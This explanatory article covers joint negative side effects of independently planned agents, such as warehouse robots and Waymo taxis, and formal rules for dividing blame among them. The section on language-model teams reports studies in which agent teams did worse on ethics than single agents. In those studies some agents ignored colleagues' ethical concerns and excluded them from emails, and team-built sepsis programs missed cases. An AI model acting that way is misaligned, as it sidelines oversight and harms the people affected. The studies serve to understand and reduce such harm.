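# Negative side effects of independently trained agents in a shared environment, and how blame assignment can reduce them

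## What is a negative side effect, and how are several agents modelled?

A negative side effect is an undesirable outcome of an agent's behaviour that its stated objective neither requires nor penalises. An agent is any system that observes its situation and picks actions in pursuit of a task, such as a delivery robot or a self-driving car. Engineers mostly build and test these agents one at a time, each on its own job, but customers then run many of them in the same building or on the same roads. Some side effects come from a single agent, while others come from the combined behaviour of several agents that would each do little or no harm alone. A designer who tests the agents separately will not see these joint side effects. Research on them builds on earlier work about single agents and on the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of planning.

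The usual single-agent example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot has to move a box from one side of a room to the other with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The robot can do this without malfunctioning, because going round the vase takes longer and the reward is the same whether or not the vase breaks.

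A penalty for breaking the vase protects the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and the designer can't list everything a robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues attribute this difficulty to objectives that cover only one aspect of a large environment and so implicitly give no weight to the others. An agent that optimises such an objective may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to be harmful on average, because people have often arranged their surroundings the way they like them, and a careless change is more likely to make those surroundings worse than better.

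An agent with an incomplete objective usually also has an incomplete model, or description of how the world works. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) defines negative side effects as undesired effects that the agent's model leaves out. In its example, a robot pushes a box across a room as fast as it can and dirties a rug on the way, because its model includes what it needs to move quickly but not what a box does to a rug. In the paper's formal definition, the probability of a side effect depends on both the agent's path and the environment, so the same path is harmless in a room without a rug. This is one reason testing before release misses so much. An earlier survey, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020), mentions a robot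 vacuum cleaner that caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor in South Korea, a problem that became known only after the manufacturer had begun selling the machines in Asia.

A side effect can occur even when the designer chose a good goal. The survey describes self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. Everybody wanted the cars to avoid obstacles, but their software lacked the information that a car can edge forward to startle the birds into moving. Engineers later added it.

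### One robot in a warehouse

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) uses a warehouse as one of the settings for RECON, its method for dividing a single penalty among several robots. Each robot fetches a big or small shelf, carries it to a counter for processing and takes it back. Some routes run through narrow corridors that people also use, and several robots can block a corridor if they carry big shelves through it at the same time.

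A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes one such robot using states, actions, a transition function and rewards. The *state* is everything the model records about the situation at one moment. For a warehouse robot, that is its position on a grid, the size of the shelf it carries (big, small or none), how far that shelf has been processed, whether the current cell is in a narrow corridor, and whether the job is done. The state does not record whether a person wants to get past. An *action* is a move the robot can make, such as a step forward. The transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. "Markov" means that this probability does not depend on earlier history. A *reward* is a number the robot receives at each step.

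A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule that picks an action in each state. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward the robot can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s, \pi(s), s')\,\big[R(s, \pi(s), s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

Here $s'$ ranges over the possible next states, and the discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, gives rewards less weight with each further step into the future. In words, the value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the state the robot reaches.

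Suppose a robot carrying a big shelf stands at the entrance to the corridor. It receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the counter, ten steps away through the corridor. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the discounted rewards add up to about −8.03, which is the value of that route. A one-way aisle around the corridor takes fourteen steps, for a value of −10.25. The best policy for the task therefore goes through the corridor, whoever else is in it. Rustagi and Saisubramanian call the policy that is best for a robot's own task, ignoring side effects, its *naive policy*.

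### Several robots

With more than one robot, the model needs a *joint state*, which lists the state of every robot, and a *joint action*, which lists what each robot does. The number of possible joint states and joint actions grows very quickly with the number of robots. On a grid of 20 by 20 cells, one robot has 400 possible positions, two robots have 160,000 combinations of positions, and five have about ten trillion, without counting which shelves they carry.

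The decentralised Markov decision process, or Dec-MDP, adds the condition that no agent sees the whole joint state while the robots are running. *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* (Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2004) uses a definition in which each agent chooses its actions from its own partial observations, the agents' combined observations determine the full state, and one reward function scores the team. Bernstein and colleagues showed in 2002 that planning for such a team is NEXP-complete even with two agents, so no algorithm can guarantee an answer in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, whereas a single MDP can be solved in polynomial time.

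Two assumptions make the difficulty go away. The first, *transition independence*, holds when each robot's next state depends only on its own present state and its own action. The probability of a joint move is then a plain product:

$$T(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} T_i(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)$$

where $k$ is the number of robots and the subscript $i$ marks the part that belongs to robot $i$. The other is *reward independence*. In the form that Rustagi and Saisubramanian use, the team's reward is the sum of rewards that each robot earns by itself:

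$$R(s, a, s') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i(s_i, a_i, s'_i)$$

Together, the two imply that the expected total for the team is a sum of $k$ terms, where robot $i$'s policy affects only term $i$. A planner can therefore maximize the sum by maximizing each term separately. Five robots on the 20 by 20 grid then need five plans over 400 positions each, instead of one plan over ten trillion combinations.

Becker and colleagues also require that each agent can fully observe its own local state and that its observations don't depend on what the others do. They point out that a problem lacking even one of these properties doesn't split up in this way. They are less strict about the reward, which need not be a sum as long as improving one agent's part never lowers the overall reward. The extra requirements cause no problem in the warehouse, since each robot plans with its own MDP, which already assumes that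 the robot knows its own state.

Their leading example shows how the reward alone can make the split fail. Several rovers explore neighbouring areas of Mars, too far apart to interfere with each other's movements. If two of them examine the same site on the border, the second set of data adds little, so the team earns less than the sum of what each rover would have earned alone. The corridor has the same structure, with a penalty in place of a reward. Delivery rewards add up across robots, but the nuisance to people depends on how many big shelves are in the corridor at one time, which no robot can work out from its own state. The robots can therefore plan their deliveries separately, but a penalty for blocking the corridor makes their plans depend on each other again.

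Transition independence is a questionable assumption here, because it means that two robots carrying big shelves in a narrow corridor don't get in each other's way, when they surely would. Becker and colleagues can defend the assumption for their other example, a group of reconnaissance drones, because one square of the map stands for a mile of airspace and there is room for all of them. *Scalable Planning in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2021) defines a weaker version of the property, in which other agents may shift a robot's transition probabilities by no more than a fixed bound. Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume full independence and leave its relaxation to future work.

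### Putting the task first

Each robot now has two objectives, making its delivery and limiting its side effects in the corridor. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum, in which the robot maximises its task reward minus some multiple of the side-effect penalty. This multiple has to convert one quantity into the other, and Saisubramanian and colleagues object that the two may have different units, such as the minutes a robot needs to push a box and the cost of cleaning a rug. They add that the weights take a lot of tuning and may not guarantee how well the robot still does its task.

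They use a *lexicographic ordering* instead, and Rustagi and Saisubramanian follow them. The name comes from dictionaries, which sort words by their second letter only when the first letters match. The robot optimises its task and uses the side-effect penalty only to choose among policies that are equally good at the task. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives theoretical support for keeping objectives separate in this way. It identifies a condition under which no single reward number can represent a strict priority, so the objectives have to stay an ordered list.

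Taken literally, the ordering does very little for the people in the corridor. Exact ties are rare. The corridor route is worth −8.03 and the aisle −10.25, so a robot that puts its task strictly first will enter the corridor however large the penalty is. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, also found a strict order too rigid, and added *slack*, the loss on the first objective that the designer will accept for the sake of the second. Their algorithm first computes $Q_1(s,a)$, the value on the main task of taking action $a$ now and acting as well as possible afterwards. It then keeps an action available for the second objective only if that value lies within a margin $\eta$ of the best:

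$$A_2(s) = \{\, a : \max_{a'} Q_1(s, a') - Q_1(s, a) \le \eta \,\}$$

Give the robot at the corridor mouth three actions:

| Action | Value on the task | Loss against the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the corridor | −8.03 | 0 |
| Wait one step | −8.62 | 0.60 |
| Turn into the one-way aisle | −10.25 | 2.22 |

A margin of 0 allows only entering the corridor. A margin of 1 also allows waiting, and a margin of 2.5 allows all three options.

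With a margin of 1, the robot never delivers the shelf. A robot waiting outside the corridor blocks nobody, so waiting beats entering on the second objective, and a single wait lowers the value by only 0.60, which is within the margin. But waiting leaves the robot in the same state, and its policy picks one action per state, so it waits again at every later step. The value of waiting forever is −20, almost 12 below the best.

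Wray and colleagues guard against this build-up by deriving the margin from the slack $\delta$, the total loss that the designer will tolerate. They set the margin to $\eta = (1-\gamma)\delta$ and prove that the robot then never loses more than $\delta$ overall, even if it gives up the full margin at every step. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a designer who accepts a total loss of 5 gets a margin of 0.25, and the robot can no longer wait forever.

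Unfortunately, the aisle is ruled out too. Its entire loss of 2.22 falls on a single action, the turn, so it fails a test designed for losses that recur at every step. The designer would gladly have accepted a total loss of 2.22. Wray and colleagues present their bound as a worst-case guarantee and say that one can relax it in practice.

Saisubramanian and colleagues compute the slack a robot needs by planning twice, once with every action allowed and once with every harmful action disabled, and taking the difference in value. This difference is the smallest total loss that avoids the side effect altogether, and for the corridor it is 2.22. If disabling the harmful actions leaves no route to the goal, the difference is infinite, the side effect is unavoidable, and the user has to set the slack by judgement. Using 2.22 as the slack in the rule of Wray and colleagues gives a margin of 0.11,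 which again excludes the aisle, so anyone who combines the two results should check which actions the rule still allows.

The calculation also doesn't account for whether removing the last of the penalty justifies the extra slack. In an example from Saisubramanian and colleagues, an agent doubles its slack, from a quarter of the task's value to a half, to remove a remaining penalty of only three units, which many users would not accept.

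Putting the task first suits mild harm. The 2020 survey describes the approach as unsuitable for safety-critical consequences, because the agent will finish its task at the expense of the lower-priority objective. That may be acceptable in a corridor where people have to wait a minute for the shelves to pass. If the same corridor leads to a fire exit, the two objectives are in the wrong order, and no amount of slack on deliveries will fix that.

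## How can agents that are harmless alone cause harm together?

When an engineer tests one warehouse robot, the others stay parked. On the 20 by 20 grid, testing two robots in turn this way covers at most 799 of the 160,000 combinations of positions, or about 0.5%. With five robots, it covers at most 1,996 of about ten trillion. The penalty for blocking the corridor depends on the combination, so it could take any value on the untested combinations without changing the test results. Testing one robot for longer doesn't help, because it only revisits the same combinations. Testing pairs would reveal the harm from two shelves in a corridor but would miss harm that requires three robots.

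Training has the same gap, because a robot that learns from its own reward has no reason to change its route unless that reward changes. Under reward independence, a second robot in the corridor doesn't change the first one's reward. The 2020 survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues listed side effects among several agents as an open problem and called for a precise way to identify the agent whose actions produce them, but when the harm is joint, there may be no single agent to identify.

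### Four shapes of joint harm

In the simplest kind of joint harm, there is no harm until the number of agents reaches a threshold. Suppose robots are carrying big shelves through a corridor, one shelf each, and a person can squeeze past one shelf but not two. If a blocked corridor carries a penalty of 10, the penalty is 0 with one robot and 10 with two or three. When there are three robots, two have to turn away before people can get through, so one robot turning away doesn't help them.

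Harm can also build up from contributions too small to notice. If a robot crossing a hallway holds up a passer-by for three seconds, nobody will complain, and an engineer will probably record no side effect. At 200 crossings an hour, the delays add up to ten minutes every hour. Single-robot tests could in principle reveal this harm if the engineer measures the three seconds and knows how many robots the customer will buy.

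In their experiments, Rustagi and Saisubramanian use a penalty that levels off as more robots join in. For a single kind of harm it is

$$R_N = \beta \log(\alpha N + 1)$$

where $N$ is the number of robots contributing to the harm, $\beta$ sets how serious the harm is, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the penalty responds to extra robots. With $\beta = 10$ and $\alpha = 1$, two robots cost 10.99, ten cost 23.98 and eleven cost 24.85. The reasoning is that an eleventh robot hardly makes a blocked corridor worse. The same shape makes half-measures less effective, since sending five of the ten robots elsewhere lowers the penalty by only a quarter.

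Under this formula, a lone robot incurs a penalty of 6.93, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the robots are harmless alone. Changing $\alpha$ doesn't fix this, because $(1+\alpha)^2$ is always greater than $1+2\alpha$, so one robot always incurs more than half the penalty of two. Rustagi and Saisubramanian describe the warehouse harm as something that several robots cause at once, so their program may assign no penalty for the first robot. If it does assign one, a test of one robot would have revealed part of the harm in their experiments.

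Finally, several agents can use up a shared resource. Suppose floor-washing robots draw on a 100-litre tank that the building's staff also need. The tank refills at 10 litres an hour, and each robot uses 3. Three robots use 9 litres an hour, so the tank stays full, but four use 12 and empty it in 50 hours. Even a 24-hour test with all four robots could miss this, because the tank would still hold 52 litres at the end.

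### Two formal statements of the problem

Rustagi and Saisubramanian call their model a *multi-agent side effects MDP*, or MASE-MDP. It is a Dec-MDP with two objectives in strict order:

$$M = \langle \mathcal{A}, S, A, T, [R_1, R_N], o_1 \succ o_2 \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of agents, $S$ and $A$ are the joint states and joint actions, and $T$ is the transition function. $R_1$ is the reward for the assigned tasks, and $R_N$ is the joint penalty for side effects. The symbol $\succ$ means that the tasks ($o_1$) take priority over limiting the side effects ($o_2$). Transitions and task rewards are independent across agents, so only $R_N$ depends on the agents' joint behavior.

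The model sorts the features that make up a state by who can change them. *Local* features belong to one agent, which controls them through its own actions, as a robot controls its position. *Static global* features affect every agent, but no agent can change them. The example is an ocean current acting on a group of underwater robots. *Dynamic global* features describe parts of the shared environment that agents can change, such as the locations and sizes of the shelves they move. The penalty depends on the dynamic global features alone:

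$$R_N(s) = \Omega(\vec{f}_{gd})$$

where $\vec{f}_{gd}$ lists the values of those features in the joint state $s$, and $\Omega$ is whatever function turns them into a penalty.

The local and global categories can overlap. A robot and the shelf it is carrying have the same position, but that position counts as local for the robot and as dynamic and global for the shelf. The definition also puts the global features into each agent's own state, which can conflict with transition independence. If one robot's state records the shelf that another robot is carrying, the second robot changes the first one's state by putting the shelf down. The warehouse avoids this because each robot's state lists only its own shelf. The washing robots couldn't avoid it, because the tank's level depends on all of them.

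Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*, start from the same kind of Dec-MDP with the same priority for the task, but give the penalty more structure. In their formulation, which they call MANSE (multi-agent negative side effects), the penalty is a sum over small groups of agents that interact:

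$$R_N(s, a) = \sum_{l} R_l(s_l, a_l)$$

Each $l$ is one group, and $s_l$ and $a_l$ are the states and actions of its members. The designer supplies an *interaction graph* that specifies which agents belong to which group.

One of their examples has robots pushing boxes in adjacent areas. On some floors, two neighbours who push at the same time make a loud noise, which incurs a penalty of 10. Four robots in a row on such a floor form three groups, one for each pair of neighbours. If all four push, every pair makes noise and the penalty is 30. If the second robot pauses, only the third and fourth still push side by side, and the penalty falls to 10. If only the first and third push, there is no penalty. The noise comes from pushing, not from standing next to a box, so the penalty has to depend on actions as well as states. Rustagi and Saisubramanian say that their own framework could also include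 actions, but they leave them out.

Splitting the penalty greatly reduces the computation needed. In the smaller version of the box problem, a robot has 25 positions and may or may not be pushing a box, so it has 50 states. Six robots together have over 15 billion joint states, but if they are arranged in a row, each of the five neighboring pairs has only 2,500.

The two formulations suit different harms. In another of Choudhury and colleagues' examples, painting robots congest a corridor if more than one enters, with a penalty of 5, or 10 when a person is nearby. If many robots can enter the same corridor, a sum over pairs grows faster and faster, whereas the logarithmic penalty flattens out:

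| Robots in the corridor | Logarithmic penalty | Penalty of 10 for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.93 | 0 |
| 2 | 10.99 | 10 |
| 5 | 17.92 | 100 |
| 10 | 23.98 | 450 |
| 11 | 24.85 | 550 |

MANSE could reproduce the logarithmic column only with a group of all eleven robots, but Choudhury and colleagues assume that groups are much smaller than the whole team. One advantage of the sum over pairs is that a lone robot incurs no penalty.

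### What the assumptions leave out

Both formulations assume that agents do no harm in isolation, but Rustagi and Saisubramanian also allow "negligible" harm. Their formulation therefore covers the robots that delay each passer-by for three seconds. Choudhury and colleagues make no such allowance, so a strict reading of their assumption excludes harm that accumulates from small individual contributions. Neither formulation covers a robot that is already a nuisance by itself and becomes a worse one around other robots.

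The agents don't know about the harm beforehand, so people have to identify it. In RECON, a central program gets the penalty function from its designers or learns it from human feedback. In MANSE, a simulator learns the penalty from people who approve or disapprove of joint actions. Neither method can address a harm that nobody has noticed. MANSE also needs an interaction graph from the start, and it isn't obvious how a designer would know which robots can do harm together before knowing what the harm is.

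In both models, completing the task takes priority over avoiding side effects. Both cover only harm that is undesirable but not catastrophic, which excludes blocking a corridor that leads to a fire exit. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also assume that side effects don't interfere with the agents' tasks, which excludes a traffic jam in which the robots trap one another. Saisubramanian and colleagues note in their survey that side effects are relatively easy to identify when they stop an agent from finishing its task, but hard to spot at design time when they don't affect the task. The assumption therefore keeps the cases that a designer is most likely to miss.

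Choudhury and colleagues also assume that harm follows immediately from the joint action. This excludes the water tank example, where the staff run short of water two days later. The assumption suits their source of information, since someone who judges a joint action as it happens can't easily object to a later consequence. A MASE-MDP could in principle penalise a low tank by treating the water level as a dynamic global feature, but this would mean giving up transition independence.

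The agents are also cooperative, which separates joint side effects from conflict and collusion. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes these two problems from miscoordination and lists algorithmic pricing at German petrol stations as a case of collusion. Suppose two stations each earn 100 a day when they compete and 130 when both keep their prices high. Drivers pay the extra 30, so the stations profit from the harm. A robot gains nothing by blocking people in the corridor, and its route is worth −8.03 whether or not another robot is there. It could avoid blocking them by taking a longer route, whereas the stations would have to give up their extra profit to stop harming drivers.

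In a conflict of interest, one agent's gain is another's loss. The robots sharing the water tank are in conflict if they run short themselves, because every litre one takes leaves less for the others to wash their floors with. If only the staff run short, the shortage is a side effect. The corridor is not a case of miscoordination in the usual sense, where agents fail to reach a common goal, because the robots all make their deliveries.

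### Honking taxis in San Francisco

In the summer of 2024, Waymo's driverless taxis kept people awake in San Francisco by honking at each other in a car park at Second and Harrison Streets, where they parked and recharged between rides. According to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*, the honking began on 28 July and continued even after engineers had updated the software at least twice. Waymo told the Los Angeles Times, in *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024), that its vehicles "may briefly honk" in its car parks. A neighbour objected to the word "briefly" because the honking happened several times a day.

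The robotaxis honked because of a safety feature. As ABC7 News reported in *Waymo shares new details on honking robotaxis in SF* (2024), the software was meant to prevent low-speed crashes, such as when someone backs out of a parking space without seeing the car behind. On a street, such honking is sensible and fairly rare. In a car park full of robotaxis, many of the reversing vehicles are other robotaxis, and heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes the result as chain reactions.

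The honking matches much of the definition of a joint side effect. A taxi alone in the car park has nothing to honk at, and an engineer testing one car would have heard the horn work as intended. The noise was immediate and unpleasant but not catastrophic, and the cars could still park and charge.

The Waymo case is only a partial match, though. The taxis belonged to one company and served one purpose, so they were not independently trained agents with separate tasks. Waymo could look for a fix in their common software without working out how much each car contributed to the noise. The cars also reacted to one another, whereas a robot in a MASE-MDP follows a plan based on its own state. The case is good evidence that testing vehicles one at a time can miss a nuisance, but it gives less support for the need to divide the blame among them.

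Waymo's robotaxis have also been criticized for causing congestion and blocking first responders in San Francisco, according to IoT World Today's *Waymo Self-Driving Taxis Get Software Update, Silences Honking* (2024). One stopped car can block a fire engine, though, and such an incident is a joint side effect only if it took several cars.

### Individually safe language models in a team

Researchers recently ran a related test on language-model agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps using software tools. The test compares a single agent with a team of agents that run on the same model.

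Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks in which business goals conflict with ethics. In ten tasks, a consultancy writes a proposal for a client, with scenarios based on US enforcement actions against companies. In the other two, a software team builds a program. With Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than a single agent on the business goals and worse on ethics. A language model graded the proposals, but human raters who didn't know which system had written each one found the same pattern in a sample of 74. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 for ethics and teams 0.38. Single agents also refused tasks more often, which accounted for about a fifth of the gap in the language model's grades.

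The transcripts suggest that harm arises when a manager splits up the task and an agent with a narrow job, such as financial projections, does its part without considering the ethics of the whole. When some agents raised concerns by email, others ignored the concerns and then left those agents out of later emails.

The gap varies by model and task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and almost disappeared in one software task, but kept its full size in the other. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two OpenAI models, but those results are hard to interpret because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone and GPT-5-mini struggled with the instructions for working in a team.

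*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) returned to the software tasks with five Claude models, comparing one coding agent with a team of a manager and eight coders. In one task, the agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs \$4,000 and discharging one costs \$500. The program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below \$1,000. It can't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the fewest that meets the 95% target, brings the average to \$1,445.

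Teams running on Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, built programs that detected sepsis cases at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's programs did. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 point. In the other task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A good result on one task was therefore a poor predictor of the result on the other, and more capable models were not reliably safer in teams.

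Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to a diffusion of responsibility. Coders in a team kept to their own modules, and teams were less likely than a single agent to test the complete program on real data or to fix the harm they found. Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. This advantage fell to 4 points when the analysis controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. That result is correlational and relies on labels from a language model that knew how each run had ended, although the model had to support each label with a quotation. The explanation also fit the news recommender less well. However, an experimental change supports it. Most teams came close to the single agent when one coder was in charge of the whole system's safety and the manager wrote down the safety requirements. Reviews by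 other agents didn't reliably have this effect.

Adding a second agent can also make a system safer. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 49 hazardous requests, both alone and in pairs where one agent could delegate to the other. Four models carried out more of the requests in pairs, and two carried out fewer. The delegating agent was also under pressure to perform, so delegation may not explain the whole difference.

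These teams are only partly comparable to the robots in the corridor. The sepsis agents are explicitly told to catch nearly all cases, so a missed case isn't strictly a side effect. The coders work on one product, while each robot has its own delivery. A coder's job in a team also differs from its job alone, whereas a robot in the corridor does exactly what it did when an engineer tested it in an empty building.

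## How can responsibility for a joint outcome be divided?

The team receives a single penalty for blocking a corridor, but each robot plans separately and needs its own penalty. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, says that finding out who caused an outcome only requires keeping records when there is one agent. With several agents, someone has to choose a rule for splitting the penalty, and the available rules give different results even in very small cases.

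Suppose the joint penalty is 12 whenever at least two big shelves are in the corridor, and zero when there is only one. Two or three robots are carrying big shelves through the corridor, and one more robot is passing through without a shelf. As before, $R_N(s)$ is the joint penalty, and $s_{-i}$ is the joint state $s$ with robot $i$ removed.

### Taking one robot away

Under the *but-for test*, familiar from law, an agent caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Robot $i$ caused the blockage if

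$$R_N(s) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad R_N(s_{-i}) = 0$$

With two big shelves in the corridor, both robots carrying them meet this condition. With three, no robot meets it, because if any one were removed, the other two would still block the way. By this test, no robot caused the blockage. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) makes the same point with elections. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote caused the victory by this test, but if he wins 11–0, no single vote did.

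A broader test, NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), closes this gap. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) adapts it to systems of several agents. An agent is responsible for an outcome if it belongs to some group whose behaviour guarantees that outcome, and the rest of the group wouldn't guarantee it alone. Among three robots with big shelves, robots 1 and 2 are enough to block the corridor but robot 2 alone is not, so robot 1 is responsible. Robots 2 and 3 are responsible for the same reason. The robot without a shelf is not responsible, because it doesn't help any group block the corridor.

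Both tests give a yes or a no, and a planner needs an amount. The *difference reward* gets one from the but-for comparison by subtracting:

$$D_i(s) = R_N(s) - R_N(s_{-i})$$

When two robots have big shelves, each receives a penalty of 12, so the penalties total 24 for a harm of 12. When three robots have big shelves, none is penalized, although the harm is the same. The robot without a shelf is not penalized in either case.

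If each robot is blamed for the amount by which removing it would reduce the penalty, the total blame can be too high or too low, depending on how the penalty grows with the number of robots. If every pair of robots in the corridor adds 10, five robots incur a penalty of 100. Each belongs to four pairs and is blamed for 40, so the total is 200 because every pair is counted twice. With the logarithmic penalty in Rustagi and Saisubramanian's experiments, the total is too low. For $\beta = 10$ and $\alpha = 1$, ten robots incur a penalty of 23.98, but removing any one of them reduces it by only 0.95. Their blame adds up to 9.53, about 40% of the penalty.

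The difference reward is still very useful in practice because nothing robot $i$ does can alter $R_N(s_{-i})$, so any action that lowers its own charge lowers the joint penalty by the same amount. Overcharging doesn't change this, but it can make both robots avoid the corridor when only one needed to. The zero charge is a worse problem. With three robots, none can reduce the penalty alone, so none has a reason to move, and the corridor stays blocked.

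The difference reward has several variants. *Wonderful Life Utility* compares the team's score with what it would be if the agent had contributed nothing, usually by fixing its action at a neutral value. *D++* adds imaginary copies of an agent to detect contributions that count only when several agents act together.

### Averaging over every order of arrival

Lloyd Shapley proposed his rule in 1953 for sharing the gains of a coalition. Applied to the corridor, it has the robots enter one at a time and charges each for the rise in the penalty at the moment it enters. The charge depends on the order, so the *Shapley value* averages over all possible orders:

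$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq \mathcal{A} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(k-|C|-1)!}{k!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

Here $k$ is the number of robots, $C$ is any group that leaves out robot $i$, and $v(C)$ is the penalty if only the robots in $C$ were in the corridor. The fraction is the share of entry orders in which exactly the robots in $C$ come before robot $i$.

When two robots carry big shelves, the second of them to enter raises the penalty from 0 to 12. Each is second in half the orders, so each is assigned 6. When three robots carry them, the second to enter still triggers the whole penalty and the third adds nothing. Each is second in two of the six orders, so each is assigned 4. The robot without a shelf never raises the penalty, so it is assigned 0.

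The shares always add up to the penalty, which prevents double counting and ensures that agents are still penalized when more of them contribute than it takes to cause the harm. For example, eleven robots with big shelves would each receive a penalty of 1.09.

Unlike the difference reward, however, this rule lets a robot lower its own charge without helping anybody. If one of three robots turns away, its charge falls from 4 to 0, but the corridor stays blocked and the other two are now charged 6 each. Whether that matters depends on what the others do. If a second robot also turns away, the corridor opens, and the charge of 4 will have encouraged both robots to make a useful change.

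### Counting the changes that would make one robot decisive

Chockler and Halpern keep the but-for comparison but allow it to be made in a slightly different world. If $m$ is the smallest number of other changes after which the outcome depends on this agent alone, its *degree of responsibility* is

$$\frac{1}{m+1}$$

An agent that isn't a cause has degree 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters must switch before one vote is decisive, so each supporter's degree is 1/6. At 1001–0 it is 1/501.

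When two robots carry big shelves in the corridor, each is decisive, so $m = 0$ and both have degree 1. When three do, one of the others has to leave before a given robot becomes decisive, so each has degree 1/2. The robot without a shelf has degree 0. The degrees add up to 2 with two robots and 1.5 with three, rather than to 1 as shares would. Multiplying each degree by the penalty would give total penalties of 24 and 18 for a harm of 12, so a designer who wanted to penalize robots this way would have to rescale the degrees.

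*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests that $1/2^m$ comes closer to people's intuitions in some contexts. The two formulas give the same result for three robots. With eleven, nine others must leave before one robot is decisive, so its degree of responsibility drops from 1/10 to 1/512 under the alternative.

People seem to judge responsibility roughly as Chockler and Halpern's model does. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on explanation, Gerstenberg and Lagnado had groups play a game in which each player counted triangles, then asked how responsible each player was for the result. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted the answers better than a simple counterfactual model or one based on how far each player's count was from the truth. The experiment tested human judgement, so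 it doesn't show that dividing a penalty this way would make robots behave better.

The structural model behind the definition also records how an outcome came about. Chockler and Halpern borrow an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, though Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is 0. A Shapley value calculated only from who threw would split the responsibility equally, since either throw was enough. Like Billy, a robot that enters a corridor two others have already blocked has no responsibility for starting the blockage, but a penalty that depends only on how many shelves are present treats it the same as the other two.

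Chockler and Halpern use the word "blame" differently, to mean the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected to have. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live rifle has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10.

### What the agents could have expected

Basing blame on a person's expectations causes problems when those expectations include what other people will do. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of 100 fishermen who live by a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each thinks it very likely that ten others will overfish anyway, so they all overfish and the fish die out. Each fisherman was right that his own catch would hardly matter. If blame is defined for one person at a time,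 each fisherman's blame is close to 0, even though the group is plainly at fault.

Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with groups. They compare the situation $E$, as somebody expected it to unfold, with every alternative $E'$ that the group $G$ could have brought about by coordinating:

$$gb(G) = \max_{E'}\ \delta(E, E') \cdot \frac{W - \max\big(c(E') - c(E),\, 0\big)}{W}$$

The term $\delta$ is how much less likely the harm is under the alternative, or 0 if the harm is no less likely. The cost $c$ includes the effort of coordinating and the cost of the actions that follow. The number $W$, which must be larger than any of the costs, determines how much a given cost reduces the blame. If the fishermen share no language and can't coordinate, the fraction is close to 0 and so is the blame. If a modest fine would have stopped the overfishing, the group is very much to blame.

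Suppose that a robot in the corridor loses 2.22 on its own task by turning into the aisle, that $W$ is 20, and that every robot knows where the others are going. With two big shelves, either robot can clear the way by itself, so each group of one has a blame of 0.89, and so does the pair. With three big shelves, one robot alone can achieve nothing, but any two can clear the corridor at a combined loss of 4.44, so each pair has a blame of 0.78.

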